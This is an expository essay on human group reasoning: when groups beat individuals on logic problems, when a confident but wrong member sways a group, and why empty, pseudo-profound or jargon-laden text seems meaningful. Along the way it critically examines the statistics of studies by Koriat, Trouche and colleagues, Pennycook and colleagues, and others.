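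The earlier paper by Massolo and colleagues compared 119 people working alone with 120 people in groups. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals were right 61 percent of the time and groups about 50 percent. The paper reports this difference as significant, but the test seems to have counted each group member separately, even though the members gave a joint answer, which makes the result look more certain than it is. (The paper's second study does not provide further support, since it appears to describe the same 115 students as the 2025 paper.)

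Massolo and colleagues suggest that when everyone believes a conclusion, everyone looks for a way to make the argument work. This fits the argumentative theory well, because group members who all like the conclusion have no motive to look for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, which would show that the argument is invalid.

Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" described their groups best, since it matched 79 percent of the group answers. But "truth supported wins" matched 77 percent and a two-thirds majority 69 percent. Usually several members were right from the start, and then all three schemes predict the same answer. Their predictions differ when only one member was right at the start, and in those cases the group gave the correct answer only 27 percent of the time. With two possible answers, that member may also have just guessed and so had no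 argument to offer.

### When the topic is abortion

In a second study, 111 students judged syllogisms with the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion. Groups again did better overall, with 77 percent correct compared with 67 percent for individuals. The majority scheme now matched 48 percent of the correct group answers, and "truth wins" matched only 21 percent. Massolo and Traversi tentatively suggest that members were trying to persuade each other of a position on abortion instead of the right answer about the logic.

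The 21 percent is hard to interpret. In all but 5 of the 153 correct group answers, at least one member had been right beforehand, which is all that "truth wins" requires. Lone correct members also prevailed somewhat more often than in the first study, in 7 of 17 cases. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a controversial topic makes groups follow the majority.

The groups did worse than individuals on invalid arguments for conclusions the students opposed, with accuracy falling from 77 to 65 percent. This result is more awkward for the argumentative theory, because people are supposed to be especially good at finding faults in such arguments. But 92 percent of the students supported abortion rights, and 17 of the 25 groups had no opponents who would defend the other side.

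### Groups that already agree

Groups whose members share an opinion often become more extreme after discussing it, an effect known as group polarization. In a 1969 experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they did not. After the discussions, the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans.

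*Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) attributes polarization to myside bias, which goes unchecked when nobody disagrees. Some psychologists instead propose that people see where the group stands and move further in that direction to look like good members, a process that requires no arguments. A 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg found evidence for both processes, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

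Becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. Suppose five people each know a different reason to believe something, and each reason doubles the odds that it is true. Starting from even odds, each person alone should be 67 percent sure. If the reasons are independent and the five people share them, they should all be 97 percent sure. But if they all had the same reason, hearing it four more times should change nothing. They will also become overconfident if each of them knows a reason on the other side but doesn't mention it, which myside bias makes likely.

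Mercier and Landemore count a discussion as deliberation only if people produce and weigh arguments for conflicting opinions, so a discussion that goes badly can be excused as not having been deliberation. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford avoided this problem in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) by measuring disagreement in the 500 online groups before discussion began. Groups improved more when their members started with more distinct answers, and the number of distinct answers predicted improvement better than whether one of them was correct. However, their measure gave credit for partly correct answers, and a group that already includes a solver has less room to improve.

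### Disputes that are unlike the puzzles

Few real disputes meet Laughlin's conditions for demonstrating an answer. People arguing about whether to raise the retirement age may disagree about what would be fair, lack reliable forecasts, and be unable to tell a good economic model from a bad one.

Discussion can still help, though less, with questions that nobody present can settle. Some of Mercier and Claidière's festival groups estimated the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, which is 73, and discussion reduced the average error from 55 to 48. For the number of goals scored at the 2010 World Cup, it reduced the average error from 96 to 52. But there the improvement came from people with extreme guesses moving towards the rest, and the groups' average estimates did not consistently improve.

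Mercier and Landemore believe that the results from logic problems partly carry over to politics, as long as some answers to political questions are better than others. Under Laughlin's third condition, the people who are wrong must also be able to recognise the better answer when they hear it. In a dispute about pensions, they may know too little to do so.

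## When does a confident member who is wrong carry the group?

People who cannot judge an argument for themselves may go by how confident the speaker sounds, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This helps a group when the most confident member is right, but when that member is wrong, it can lead the others to adopt the mistake.

### Why confidence is a useful cue

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate the heuristic with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ben knows nothing about either place, but Ava's sister has eaten at both and much prefers one. If Ava speaks with more conviction than Ben, he will probably do well to follow her, even if she never mentions her sister. This works only if people show confidence in proportion to what they know and the two friends want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know far more than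 his customer, but his confidence that a car will last five more years is weak evidence because he wants to sell it.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students, giving one member good evidence and the other poor evidence. Both earned the most if they agreed on the correct picture, less if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. When they had to match a police likeness to one of nine faces, the pairs agreed on the face the good evidence pointed to in 61 percent of trials and on another face in 32 percent. When they compared the sizes of simple shapes, the figures were 86 and 8 percent. The 32 percent overstates how often the badly informed partner prevailed, because in a pilot study people who had the good likeness and worked alone chose a wrong face 27 percent of the time. The results were similar when pairs typed messages instead of talking, so the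 heuristic does not seem to depend on a firm voice or a steady gaze. But the experiments varied people's evidence rather than their confidence, and the better-informed members may have persuaded some of their partners by describing what they saw.

Probability theory shows how much a confident opinion should count. If a member of a group has a probability *c* of being right, the best weight for her vote is

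log(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

provided that members know how reliable they are and form their opinions independently. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give the example of three students who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76 percent sure that he is innocent, so her vote has a weight of about 1.15. The others are each 51 percent sure that he is guilty, and their votes have a weight of only 0.04 each. The first student should therefore outvote the other two, and the group should be about 75 percent sure that the suspect is innocent. When seven groups of three students judged whether a coin was biased, they were about as accurate as this rule, although they weighted their members more equally than it prescribes.

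The rule fails if the first student overestimates herself. If she is right only half the time when she claims to be 76 percent sure, a group that follows her will also be right half the time but will still think it has a 75 percent chance of being right. Some people have an incentive to be overconfident. Van der Weele and Schwardmann report in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that people talk themselves into greater confidence when they can profit from persuading others, and that the added confidence does make them more persuasive.

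### Questions that most people get wrong

People with no such incentive can still be most confident when they are wrong. According to Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, if two people disagree about whether the capital of Norway is Copenhagen or Oslo, the more confident one is probably right. But if they disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is probably wrong.

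Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by thinking of a few clues from a pool they largely share with others, and feel confident when those clues agree. As an invented example, suppose that 70 percent of the clues about Australia point to Sydney, and each person thinks of three and goes with the majority. Then 78 percent of people will answer Sydney, and 44 percent of those people will feel sure because all three of their clues agree. Only 12.5 percent of those who answer Canberra will feel sure. If someone who answers Sydney meets someone who answers Canberra, and one is surer than the other, the surer one will be wrong about 84 percent of the time.

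To test this, Koriat paired up people who had never met and took the more confident answer from each pair. The task was to say which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. On items that most people got right, the more confident answers were correct 86 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the better member of each pair. On items that most people got wrong, accuracy was 20 percent for the more confident answers, 27 percent for the better member, and 32 percent for the less confident answers.

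Real pairs might avoid this because they can explain their answers to each other. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had students in Haifa discuss such questions face to face. In one experiment, 40 pairs compared irregular lines. In another, 40 pairs judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although most people think it is true. Averaged over the two experiments, these were the shares of correct answers:

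| Items | Students alone | More confident member's answer | Pairs after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| Most people are wrong | 34% | 31% | 25% |

On the misleading items, pairs did worse after discussion than they would have by simply following the more confident member. When partners disagreed, the more confident one prevailed in only 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second, so confidence alone did not decide the outcome. Koriat suspects that the arguments themselves were partly responsible for the worse results. If most of the clues people can think of favour the wrong answer, two people talking will mostly give each other reasons to believe it.

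The discussions also made the pairs more confident in their wrong answers to the misleading items. When the students in the geography experiment later answered these items alone again, they were right 26 percent of the time, down from 34 percent before the discussions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the argumentative theory, because exchanging reasons left people further from the truth. However, a student who correctly believed Lima is east of Miami had no way to demonstrate it without a map.

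### Confident mistakes in mathematics

Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* that confidence mattered even in mathematics, where someone who is right should be able to prove it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, gives the figures for pairs solving easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, as did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong.

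So these pairs never rejected a right answer from their more confident member, and they rejected a wrong one in 5 cases out of 12. They did better than they would have by always following the more confident member, unless all five replaced one wrong answer with another. The figures don't show how many of the 12 pairs included someone who was right. If both members were wrong, the more confident one had no correct argument to overcome. But Zarnoth and Sniezek's statistical analyses suggested that confident people had more influence than their accuracy could explain. Confidence also predicted influence better on problems with demonstrable answers than on matters of judgment, which is surprising if arguments settle the demonstrable problems.

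In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (Aramovich and Larson, 2013), some people who alone had the right answer but were not very sure of it kept quiet, so their groups did not hear it. People who were right tended to be more confident, but once the discussion started, their confidence shaped the group's preferences more than their correctness did. Correct members were more likely to demonstrate the solution when they were in the minority than when they were in the majority, presumably because a majority can settle the matter without an explanation. Groups whose goal encouraged members to learn also demonstrated solutions more often.

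Some of the silent members may have got the right answer to a multiple-choice problem only by guessing, and so had little to say. Aramovich and Larson point this out themselves, and Trouche and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid it, either by having participants write in their own answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely, or by counting an answer as correct only if the participant could justify it.

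### Arguments without a speaker

Trouche and colleagues first tested arguments without a confident speaker. They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, and after each answer they showed the student a printed argument from an earlier participant. The arguments contained no phrases that signalled confidence or doubt, such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". In 40 cases, a student who was wrong read an argument for the right answer, and 18 times the student switched to it. In 35 cases, a student who was right read an argument for the wrong answer, and no student switched.

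The next experiment tested whether confident people are harder to persuade. Of 215 people who tried the married-person problem online, 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. After reading a correct argument, 65 of them switched to the right answer, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had understood the problem from the start switched to the wrong answer.

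Among those who had been wrong, 36 percent of the less confident half and 42 percent of the more confident half switched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who rated their *reasons* more highly were more likely to switch (46 percent against 30). Trouche and colleagues had not expected this and thought it needed replication. They suggested that the argument was simple enough to give some people a sudden insight before they could start defending their old answer. Confidence seems to matter more in judgments about what people see. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes a study in which people's confidence was a better predictor than their accuracy of whether they would change their minds.

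People might have been responding to the wording of the argument rather than its logic. Trouche and colleagues tested this by changing the question to whether a married person is looking at someone who is *also* married. The answer depends on whether Linda is married, so "impossible to tell" becomes correct and the old argument for "yes" no longer works. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly switched after reading that argument. In a parallel test with the original question, 21 of 50 people who had been wrong switched to "yes". But the invalid argument was easy to reject because it was about a married person looking at an unmarried one, so it didn't address the new question. An argument with a subtler flaw might have fooled more people.

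The valid argument was not unusually persuasive either. The researchers randomly picked five correct arguments written by earlier participants, and each persuaded between 33 and 63 percent of its readers.

### Unsure solvers in groups

People in a conversation can hear who is confident, and they can also ask questions and reply. Trouche and colleagues therefore had 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel try the married-person problem alone, rate their confidence, and then discuss the problem in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups they analysed included someone who had solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer, as "truth wins" predicts. In four of these groups, the solver was not the most confident member. In five, a single solver convinced people who all agreed on the same wrong answer.

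The perfect record depends partly on leaving out one group that included a solver but did not adopt the expected answer. Its members argued that a widower or someone in a civil union might count as neither married nor unmarried. The researchers excluded the group because they judged that its members had understood the logic. Counting it as a failure would make the record 11 out of 12, which is still impressive, but only four groups had a correct member facing a more confident member who was wrong.

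Of the 55 students whose groups ended with the right answer, 31 could later solve two new problems of the same type on their own. The other 24 may have accepted the group's answer without understanding it, or they may have understood the first problem without being able to apply the idea to new ones.

The last experiment tested 151 French children, aged about ten or eleven, on three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver got the right answer, including 11 of the 12 in which the solver was not the most confident member. On the third, only 8 of 13 groups with a solver did. That problem was to work out the profit of a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. His profit is €20, because he paid €140 and received €160, but the usual wrong answer is €10.

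The mistake is to count buying the stamp back as a €10 loss because the collector paid €80 for something he had sold for €70. A child can find the right answer by adding up the payments and still be unable to explain what is wrong with this reasoning. She then has little to say to a classmate who is sure the answer is €10. In another study that Trouche and colleagues cite, the share of undergraduates who made the mistake fell from 46 to 12 percent when the trades involved two different objects.

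Trouche and colleagues write that confident children often won on this problem even when they were wrong, but there are too few groups to show that confidence was the reason. The right answer won in 4 of the 6 groups in which a solver was the most confident member, and in 4 of the other 7. The difference is bigger when the two sides are compared by average confidence, but the groups are still few. The right answer won in 7 of the 9 groups in which its side was more confident on average, and in 1 of the other 4.

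### How the choice of problem matters

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems in which arguments were most likely to prevail, which they call a limiting case. If confidence had decided even these discussions, it would probably decide most others. That arguments prevailed shows that people are *able* to judge an argument on its merits when a less confident person makes it, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not mean arguments usually win.

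This largely reconciles their results with Koriat's. The bat-and-ball problem and the statement about Lima both mislead most people, but someone who has solved the first can show the others that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to the right total, while someone who is right about Lima has no such demonstration to offer. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, reports a study of teams that reached a similar conclusion. Making an answer easier to demonstrate may be the best way to help one correct member convince the rest. Nate Meikle, a business professor quoted in the article, adds that people at work may also want to please their boss, a motive largely absent from experiments on students.

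The difference between problems does not explain Zarnoth and Sniezek's result so easily, because people should be able to demonstrate the answers to easy mathematics problems. Perhaps some partners who were right had guessed or did not dare to object, or both partners were often wrong. Trouche and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind for an experiment by Levin and Druyan, in which confident children persuaded others of the wrong answer to a physics problem. The 13-year-olds had to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which they had probably never been taught to do.

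That seems a fair point about the physics problem. But if researchers call a problem non-demonstrable only after a group has failed to solve it, no result could count against the claim that arguments beat confidence on demonstrable problems. To avoid this, they could first measure how many people a printed version of the correct argument persuades, and then have an unsure person present the same argument against a confident opponent.

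### When the mistake comes to light

Confidence would be a more reliable cue if people lost credibility for being confident and wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found evidence of this in how people judge witnesses. A mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure about it, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. Pulford and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people usually presume a speaker's confidence reflects accuracy, but revise that judgment when they learn otherwise.

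In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that confident speakers stake some of their reputation on being right. This gives listeners a reason to believe them, but it also explains why they lose more trust when they are wrong. In three of the four experiments, two advisers gave the same advice, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the hesitant one more. Both advisers had been equally wrong, so participants were penalising misplaced confidence as well as error.

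Two of the experiments compared a confident adviser with a competent one. Participants followed both, but the confident adviser lost more trust when the advice turned out to be bad. This fits the idea that expressing confidence is a commitment, because participants had relied on her assurance when they believed her. It also fits Sperber's reply to Michaelian that a falsehood can damage a speaker's reputation.

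Confident speakers are penalized for being wrong only if somebody finds out. Koriat's pairs grew more confident in their wrong answers, which gives people little reason to check them. A group may also act on bad advice long before it discovers the mistake. Even then, the speaker may escape the penalty by denying that she promised anything, which is presumably easier if she only looked confident than if she said "I'm certain".

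Losing trust for confident mistakes could also give people who are right but unsure a reason to hedge or keep quiet, as some of Aramovich and Larson's participants did. A group can reduce this problem by asking hesitant members for their reasons before it settles on an answer.

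## Why does impressive but empty text pass as meaningful?

People who are confident and wrong lose trust once the facts come out, but some sentences are too vague to be wrong. Pseudo-profound text is grammatical and sounds impressive but has no definite meaning, as in "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." Checking such a sentence for plausibility does not help much, because it is hard to say which of the listener's beliefs it would contradict. If the sentence also comes without an author, the listener cannot judge it by its source either.

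### Rating random sentences

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports the first experiments on how people respond to impressive but empty text. The paper takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech meant to impress without concern for the truth.

Their first ten sentences came from two websites. One shuffles words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on alternative medicine, into grammatical sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." The other does the same with a list of New Age words. Because it is grammatical, "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" looks like an attempt to communicate something, while the same words in a different order, "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract," are obviously a jumble.

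The researchers told 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada that the sentences came from "relevant websites" and asked them to think about what each one might mean, then rate it from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27 percent of the students gave an average rating above 3, and 18 percent gave one below 2. In a second study, 187 American online workers rated real tweets by Chopra 2.77 on average and random sentences 2.46, and the two sets of ratings correlated at .88. The researchers chose the tweets for their vagueness, so the study is not a fair test of Chopra's writing in general.

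Students who did better on puzzles like the bat and ball gave the random sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −.33), as did students with larger vocabularies (−.37). Religious students (.27) and those who tended to take statements like "A rock lives for a long time" literally (.31) gave higher ratings. In the second study, belief in the paranormal (.35) and reliance on intuition (.30) also went with higher ratings. These relationships are modest. Vocabulary, the best predictor in the first study, accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in ratings.

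Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objects that the researchers declared the sentences empty in advance because a computer had generated them, regardless of their effect on readers. Someone who contemplates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" might gain a real insight. In their reply, *It's still bullshit* (2016), Pennycook and colleagues agree that readers can find meaning in random sentences, but they define bullshit by how someone produced it, not by how others interpret it. They also argue that if finding the meaning took skill, good reasoners should have given higher ratings, especially to the sentences people found most profound. Instead, scores on a set of reasoning problems correlated at −.36 with ratings of the five most highly rated sentences and −.23 with ratings of the five lowest. A random sentence could still make sense by luck, but it is very unlikely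 that most do.

### Poor detection or generous ratings?

Someone might rate an empty sentence highly because she cannot tell it from a meaningful one, or because she rates everything highly. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Sensitivity is how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, and response bias is how readily she says "yes" to either kind. Belief-bias researchers use the same distinction to separate discernment from leniency.

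Suppose that Nina and Omar each read a mixture of empty and meaningful sentences and say whether each is profound. Let *F* be the share of empty sentences that a person calls profound, and *H* the share of meaningful ones. The usual measures are

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent and about 1.5 for 93 percent. A negative bias means that the person is lenient.

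| Rater | Empty sentences called profound | Meaningful sentences called profound | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 50% | 93% | 1.5 | −0.75 |

A test with only empty sentences would have given Nina and Omar the same score. But Nina cannot tell empty sentences from meaningful ones, while Omar can but leans toward accepting both. If he became stricter until his bias was zero, he would accept only 23 percent of the empty sentences and still accept 77 percent of the meaningful ones. If Nina became stricter, she would reject more of both kinds equally.

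Pennycook and colleagues' first two studies could not show whether people tell empty sentences from meaningful ones, because they included no meaningful sentences. The third study added motivational quotations, such as "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence", and plain statements, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention." On a five-point scale of profundity, the quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and Chopra's tweets 2.72, and the plain statements 1.44. In the fourth study, the quotations averaged 3.13 and the random sentences 2.29. So people could tell the difference to some extent, but in the third study the gap was only a third of a point.

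A general tendency to give high ratings played a part. In the third study, 22 of the 114 participants found even the plain statements somewhat profound, and they rated the empty sentences higher than the other participants did. In the fourth study, people who rated the quotations highly tended to rate the empty sentences highly too (a correlation of .43).

The researchers measured sensitivity by subtracting each person's average rating of the empty sentences from their average rating of the quotations. Good reasoners had a larger gap in the third study (.23). In the fourth, the relationship was too weak to be reliable (.10), although it was stronger among people who didn't know who Chopra was (.19). People who believed in conspiracy theories or alternative medicine rated both the empty sentences and the quotations higher, and their gap was about the same as other people's. Their higher ratings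 of the empty sentences therefore seem to reflect generous rating more than a failure to detect emptiness.

In *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2018), Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues point out that this measure can give the wrong answer. Every rating from 2 to 5 on the five-point scale means that a sentence is at least somewhat profound. A person who gives every empty sentence a 2 and every quotation a 5 has a gap of 3, even though she has rated all the empty sentences somewhat profound. A person who gives every empty sentence a 1 and every quotation a 2 has sorted them perfectly but has a gap of only 1.

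Bainbridge and colleagues replaced the scale with two options for agreeing that a sentence was profound and two for disagreeing, and analysed the answers with signal detection theory. Across two studies of 297 people, more intelligent participants gave empty sentences lower ratings, generally because they were better at telling them from profound ones. People prone to seeing patterns that aren't there were worse at telling them apart in the first study, but the second was less conclusive. These studies support the claim that some people fail to detect emptiness better than the subtraction does.

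Even signal detection needs a standard for which sentences are profound, and researchers don't agree on one. Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism*, list "A wet person does not fear the rain" as a mundane statement, although Pennycook and colleagues had used it as a profound one. Someone who finds motivational quotations trite and random sentences meaningless may give everything a 1, and would then appear to have no sensitivity though nothing has fooled her. The tendency to rate all sentences generously also matters more in some studies than in others. Ratings of the two kinds of sentence correlated at .52 in Pfattheicher and Schindler's study but at only .21 in a Swedish one, *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*.

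Pennycook and colleagues suggest that generous ratings might come from the automatic belief that Gilbert described. But someone who is unsure may also give a generous rating without such belief, by choosing a number near the middle of the scale, which in these studies meant "fairly profound".

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

Technical language can make an argument more impressive even when it adds nothing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience than without it. Neuroscientists did not, and sometimes found them less satisfying with it. Weisberg and two other colleagues reported further evidence for the effect in 2015. Pictures of brains seem less effective than words, since replications suggest a brain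 image alone may not make a claim more convincing.

Kimmo Eriksson (2012) did something similar with mathematics in *The nonsense math effect*. He had moved from pure mathematics to the social sciences and suspected that people there were too easily impressed by equations. He recruited 200 Americans online who had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. They read the abstracts of two published studies and rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100. One study was about how a fishing and foraging people share food, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects".

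The extra sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It made no real difference to the 69 participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, who rated the altered abstract 1.3 points lower. The 84 with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and 31 with other degrees, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not make participants less susceptible to the effect.

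Eriksson thinks that people without mathematical training could not see that the equation was meaningless, though he notes that the groups may have differed in other ways. But participants didn't need mathematics to notice that something was wrong, because neither abstract had mentioned sequential effects. They may also have been crediting extra work rather than the symbols, since a study that develops a model has usually achieved more than one that doesn't. An experimenter could test this by adding the same sentence without the equation.

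For *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) turned real physical laws into nonsense by replacing the key words with others from a physics glossary. One example was the claim that transverse waves disappear when the "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon" equals the photon's scattered matrix. Across three studies with 1,948 Americans, people who rated these sentences as more truthful also tended to find pseudo-profound text more profound. People who believed strongly in the value of science were more likely to accept both kinds, especially the scientific kind. The link between accepting one kind and accepting the other was weaker among people who knew more science.

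Two of the studies also included genuine laws in difficult language. One was that no cyclic transformation can have as its only final result the turning of heat from a source at uniform temperature into work. A reader who knows no physics may find this no more sensible than the stiff photon, and would need to know who wrote each sentence to tell the two apart.

### Nonsense from a scientist or a guru

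An experiment in 24 countries shows how much the supposed author matters. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, gave 10,195 people two short passages from one of the websites that Pennycook and colleagues had used. They attributed one passage to an authority in particle physics, pictured in front of a blackboard covered with equations, and the other to a spiritual authority, pictured in robes against a purple galaxy. Both men were fictitious, and the researchers varied which passage they attributed to each.

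Participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points more credible on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated it higher than the guru's in every country. Seventy-six percent rated his passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55 percent for the guru's. The researchers had expected religious people to favour the guru, which would have left little difference overall. Religious people did favour the scientist less, but the estimates imply that even someone two standard deviations more religious than average would prefer him by about 0.3 points.

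People may have guessed the experiment was about the two authors, since they saw both. But when the researchers counted only the first passage each person read, the difference was slightly larger (0.83).

The median rating was exactly at the midpoint, and Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that many participants chose it because they couldn't tell. This fits poorly with the most common reading of such results, that people will believe any nonsense from a scientist. Every passage was attributed to someone, so the guru may have made the text less credible rather than the scientist making it more so. The experiment also included no meaningful passages, so it cannot show whether people were worse at detecting nonsense from the scientist or only more willing to give him the benefit of the doubt.

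### Sperber's guru effect

People usually find a statement more believable if it is easy to read and understand, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. Repetition increases fluency, which helps explain why repeated claims seem truer. But fluency cannot explain why people find a sentence profound. The plain statements in Pennycook and colleagues' third study were the easiest to understand, and people found them the least profound. The random sentences have simple grammar and mostly familiar words, but their overall meaning is hard to work out.

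In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that this difficulty can add to a text's appeal. Readers normally consider obscurity a flaw, but they often admire it in a famous thinker. In *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), the French version of the essay, he mentions living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, all known to be difficult to interpret.

His explanation begins with trust. A reader who doesn't understand a passage can blame either the author or herself. If she trusts the author, she assumes the passage means something important, perhaps too deep to put plainly. She then looks for an interpretation that would justify this assumption, credits the author with whatever she comes up with, and takes whatever still puzzles her as a sign that there is more to find.

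It can be reasonable to see obscurity as a sign of depth. Suppose a reader believes that 10 percent of a respected author's passages are profound, 85 percent are ordinary and 5 percent are empty. She fails to understand nine in ten of the profound passages, one in ten of the ordinary ones and all of the empty ones. If she doesn't understand a passage, the probability that it is profound is

(0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.40.

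Her failure to understand the passage has raised the probability that it is profound from 10 to 40 percent, because deep ideas are often difficult. But it has also raised the probability that the passage is empty from 5 to 22 percent. If half of the author's passages were empty and 40 percent were ordinary, a passage she didn't understand would have only a 14 percent chance of being profound and a 79 percent chance of being empty. So a reader can go wrong by overlooking the possibility that the passage is empty, or by trusting the author too much in the first place.

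Hoogeveen and colleagues defend this kind of trust. Scientists have often been right about things that first sounded absurd, such as the idea that injecting people with a virus can protect them from disease. A reader who believes a physicist about physics is calibrating her trust, as Sperber and colleagues say a vigilant listener should, and she has no better way to judge a claim she cannot evaluate herself.

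Empty text never gives a reader a reason to revise her trust in its author. If an adviser confidently predicts that a bridge will hold and it collapses, everyone can see that he was wrong. No event could disprove the sentence "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena." An author can therefore keep a reputation for depth indefinitely, as long as he avoids clear claims.

Sperber argues that admiration can spiral out of control when many readers respond this way. Presumably each admirer gives the next reader another reason to trust the author. But if a hundred people praise a book mainly because others have praised it, their praise is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments. The group can therefore greatly overrate the author even if each reader is behaving sensibly, given what she knows about the others.

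The guru effect doesn't directly explain the results at Waterloo, where the sentences had no named author. But the students were in a university study that asked them to think about what the sentences might mean, and Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may naturally assume that sentences in a psychology study are meant to mean something. Experiments in which people know that some sentences are randomly generated would better show how well they can detect nonsense when they have reason to look for it.

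### Does calling a sentence profound mean believing it?

Someone who rates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as profound may just enjoy the sentence or believe its author was wise, without believing anything about wholeness or phenomena. No particular action or prediction follows from the sentence. The rating is harmless by Mercier's standard, which is that gullibility matters when it leads people to act against their own interests.

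Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar used ratings of truth or credibility, as did Hoogeveen and colleagues, and these are closer to measures of belief. But people who cannot explain what a sentence means can believe only that it says something true, which is mostly a belief about the source. Such beliefs can be useful. Hoogeveen and colleagues give the example of *E* = *mc*², which people accept because they trust Einstein, often without understanding it. Unlike empty text, though, the equation has a meaning that physicists understand and have tested.

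Empty text could do harm by changing what people think of something else. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar cite a finding that paintings with pseudo-profound titles seem better than similar ones with mundane titles. They also cite evidence that people receptive to pseudo-profound text are more likely to believe fake news, but this is only a correlation, and a general readiness to accept things could explain both.

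The most important question for epistemic vigilance is whether an empty passage makes people trust its author's other claims. Suppose a speaker begins a talk with either random profundities or a few plain remarks, then says that a certain herb cures headaches. If listeners are more likely to believe him about the herb after the profundities, the empty text has led them to a belief they might act on, even if they took nothing definite from it.

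## How much must a listener know to catch a bad argument?

The claim that a herb cures headaches is specific enough to be false, but a listener can notice the error only if he knows something that conflicts with the claim. Plausibility checking therefore misses falsehoods about subjects the listener has no beliefs about.

Suppose a copper pin fits tightly into a hole in a steel plate. Someone argues that copper expands less than steel, so if both are heated, the hole will grow more than the pin and the pin will come loose. A novice can see that the conclusion follows from the premise, but he doesn't know how much metals expand, so he notices nothing wrong. An engineer rejects the argument at once because she knows that copper expands about 40 percent more than ordinary steel, which would make the pin tighter. Anyone who knows that copper expands more than steel can catch the mistake, even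 without the figure. Someone who knows a great deal about copper but not this fact would probably miss it.

The novice fails because he lacks the relevant knowledge, but a listener can also fail by not using knowledge he has. He may remember from school that a heated strip of copper and steel bends towards the steel, which shows that the copper has expanded more, but not think of the strip when he hears about the pin. A listener who falsely believes that softer metals expand less is even worse off, because the argument will seem right to him and the engineer's correction will seem wrong.

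### Easy texts and unaware novices

A novice who realises that he can't judge the premise can ask someone who can. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer has found that people are less inclined to do this when a text is easy to understand. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from 2012 in which laypeople read arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. The medical question was equally complicated in both versions of the text, but one version was full of technical terms and the other replaced them with familiar words. People who read the easy version agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgment of it more, and felt less need to consult an expert.

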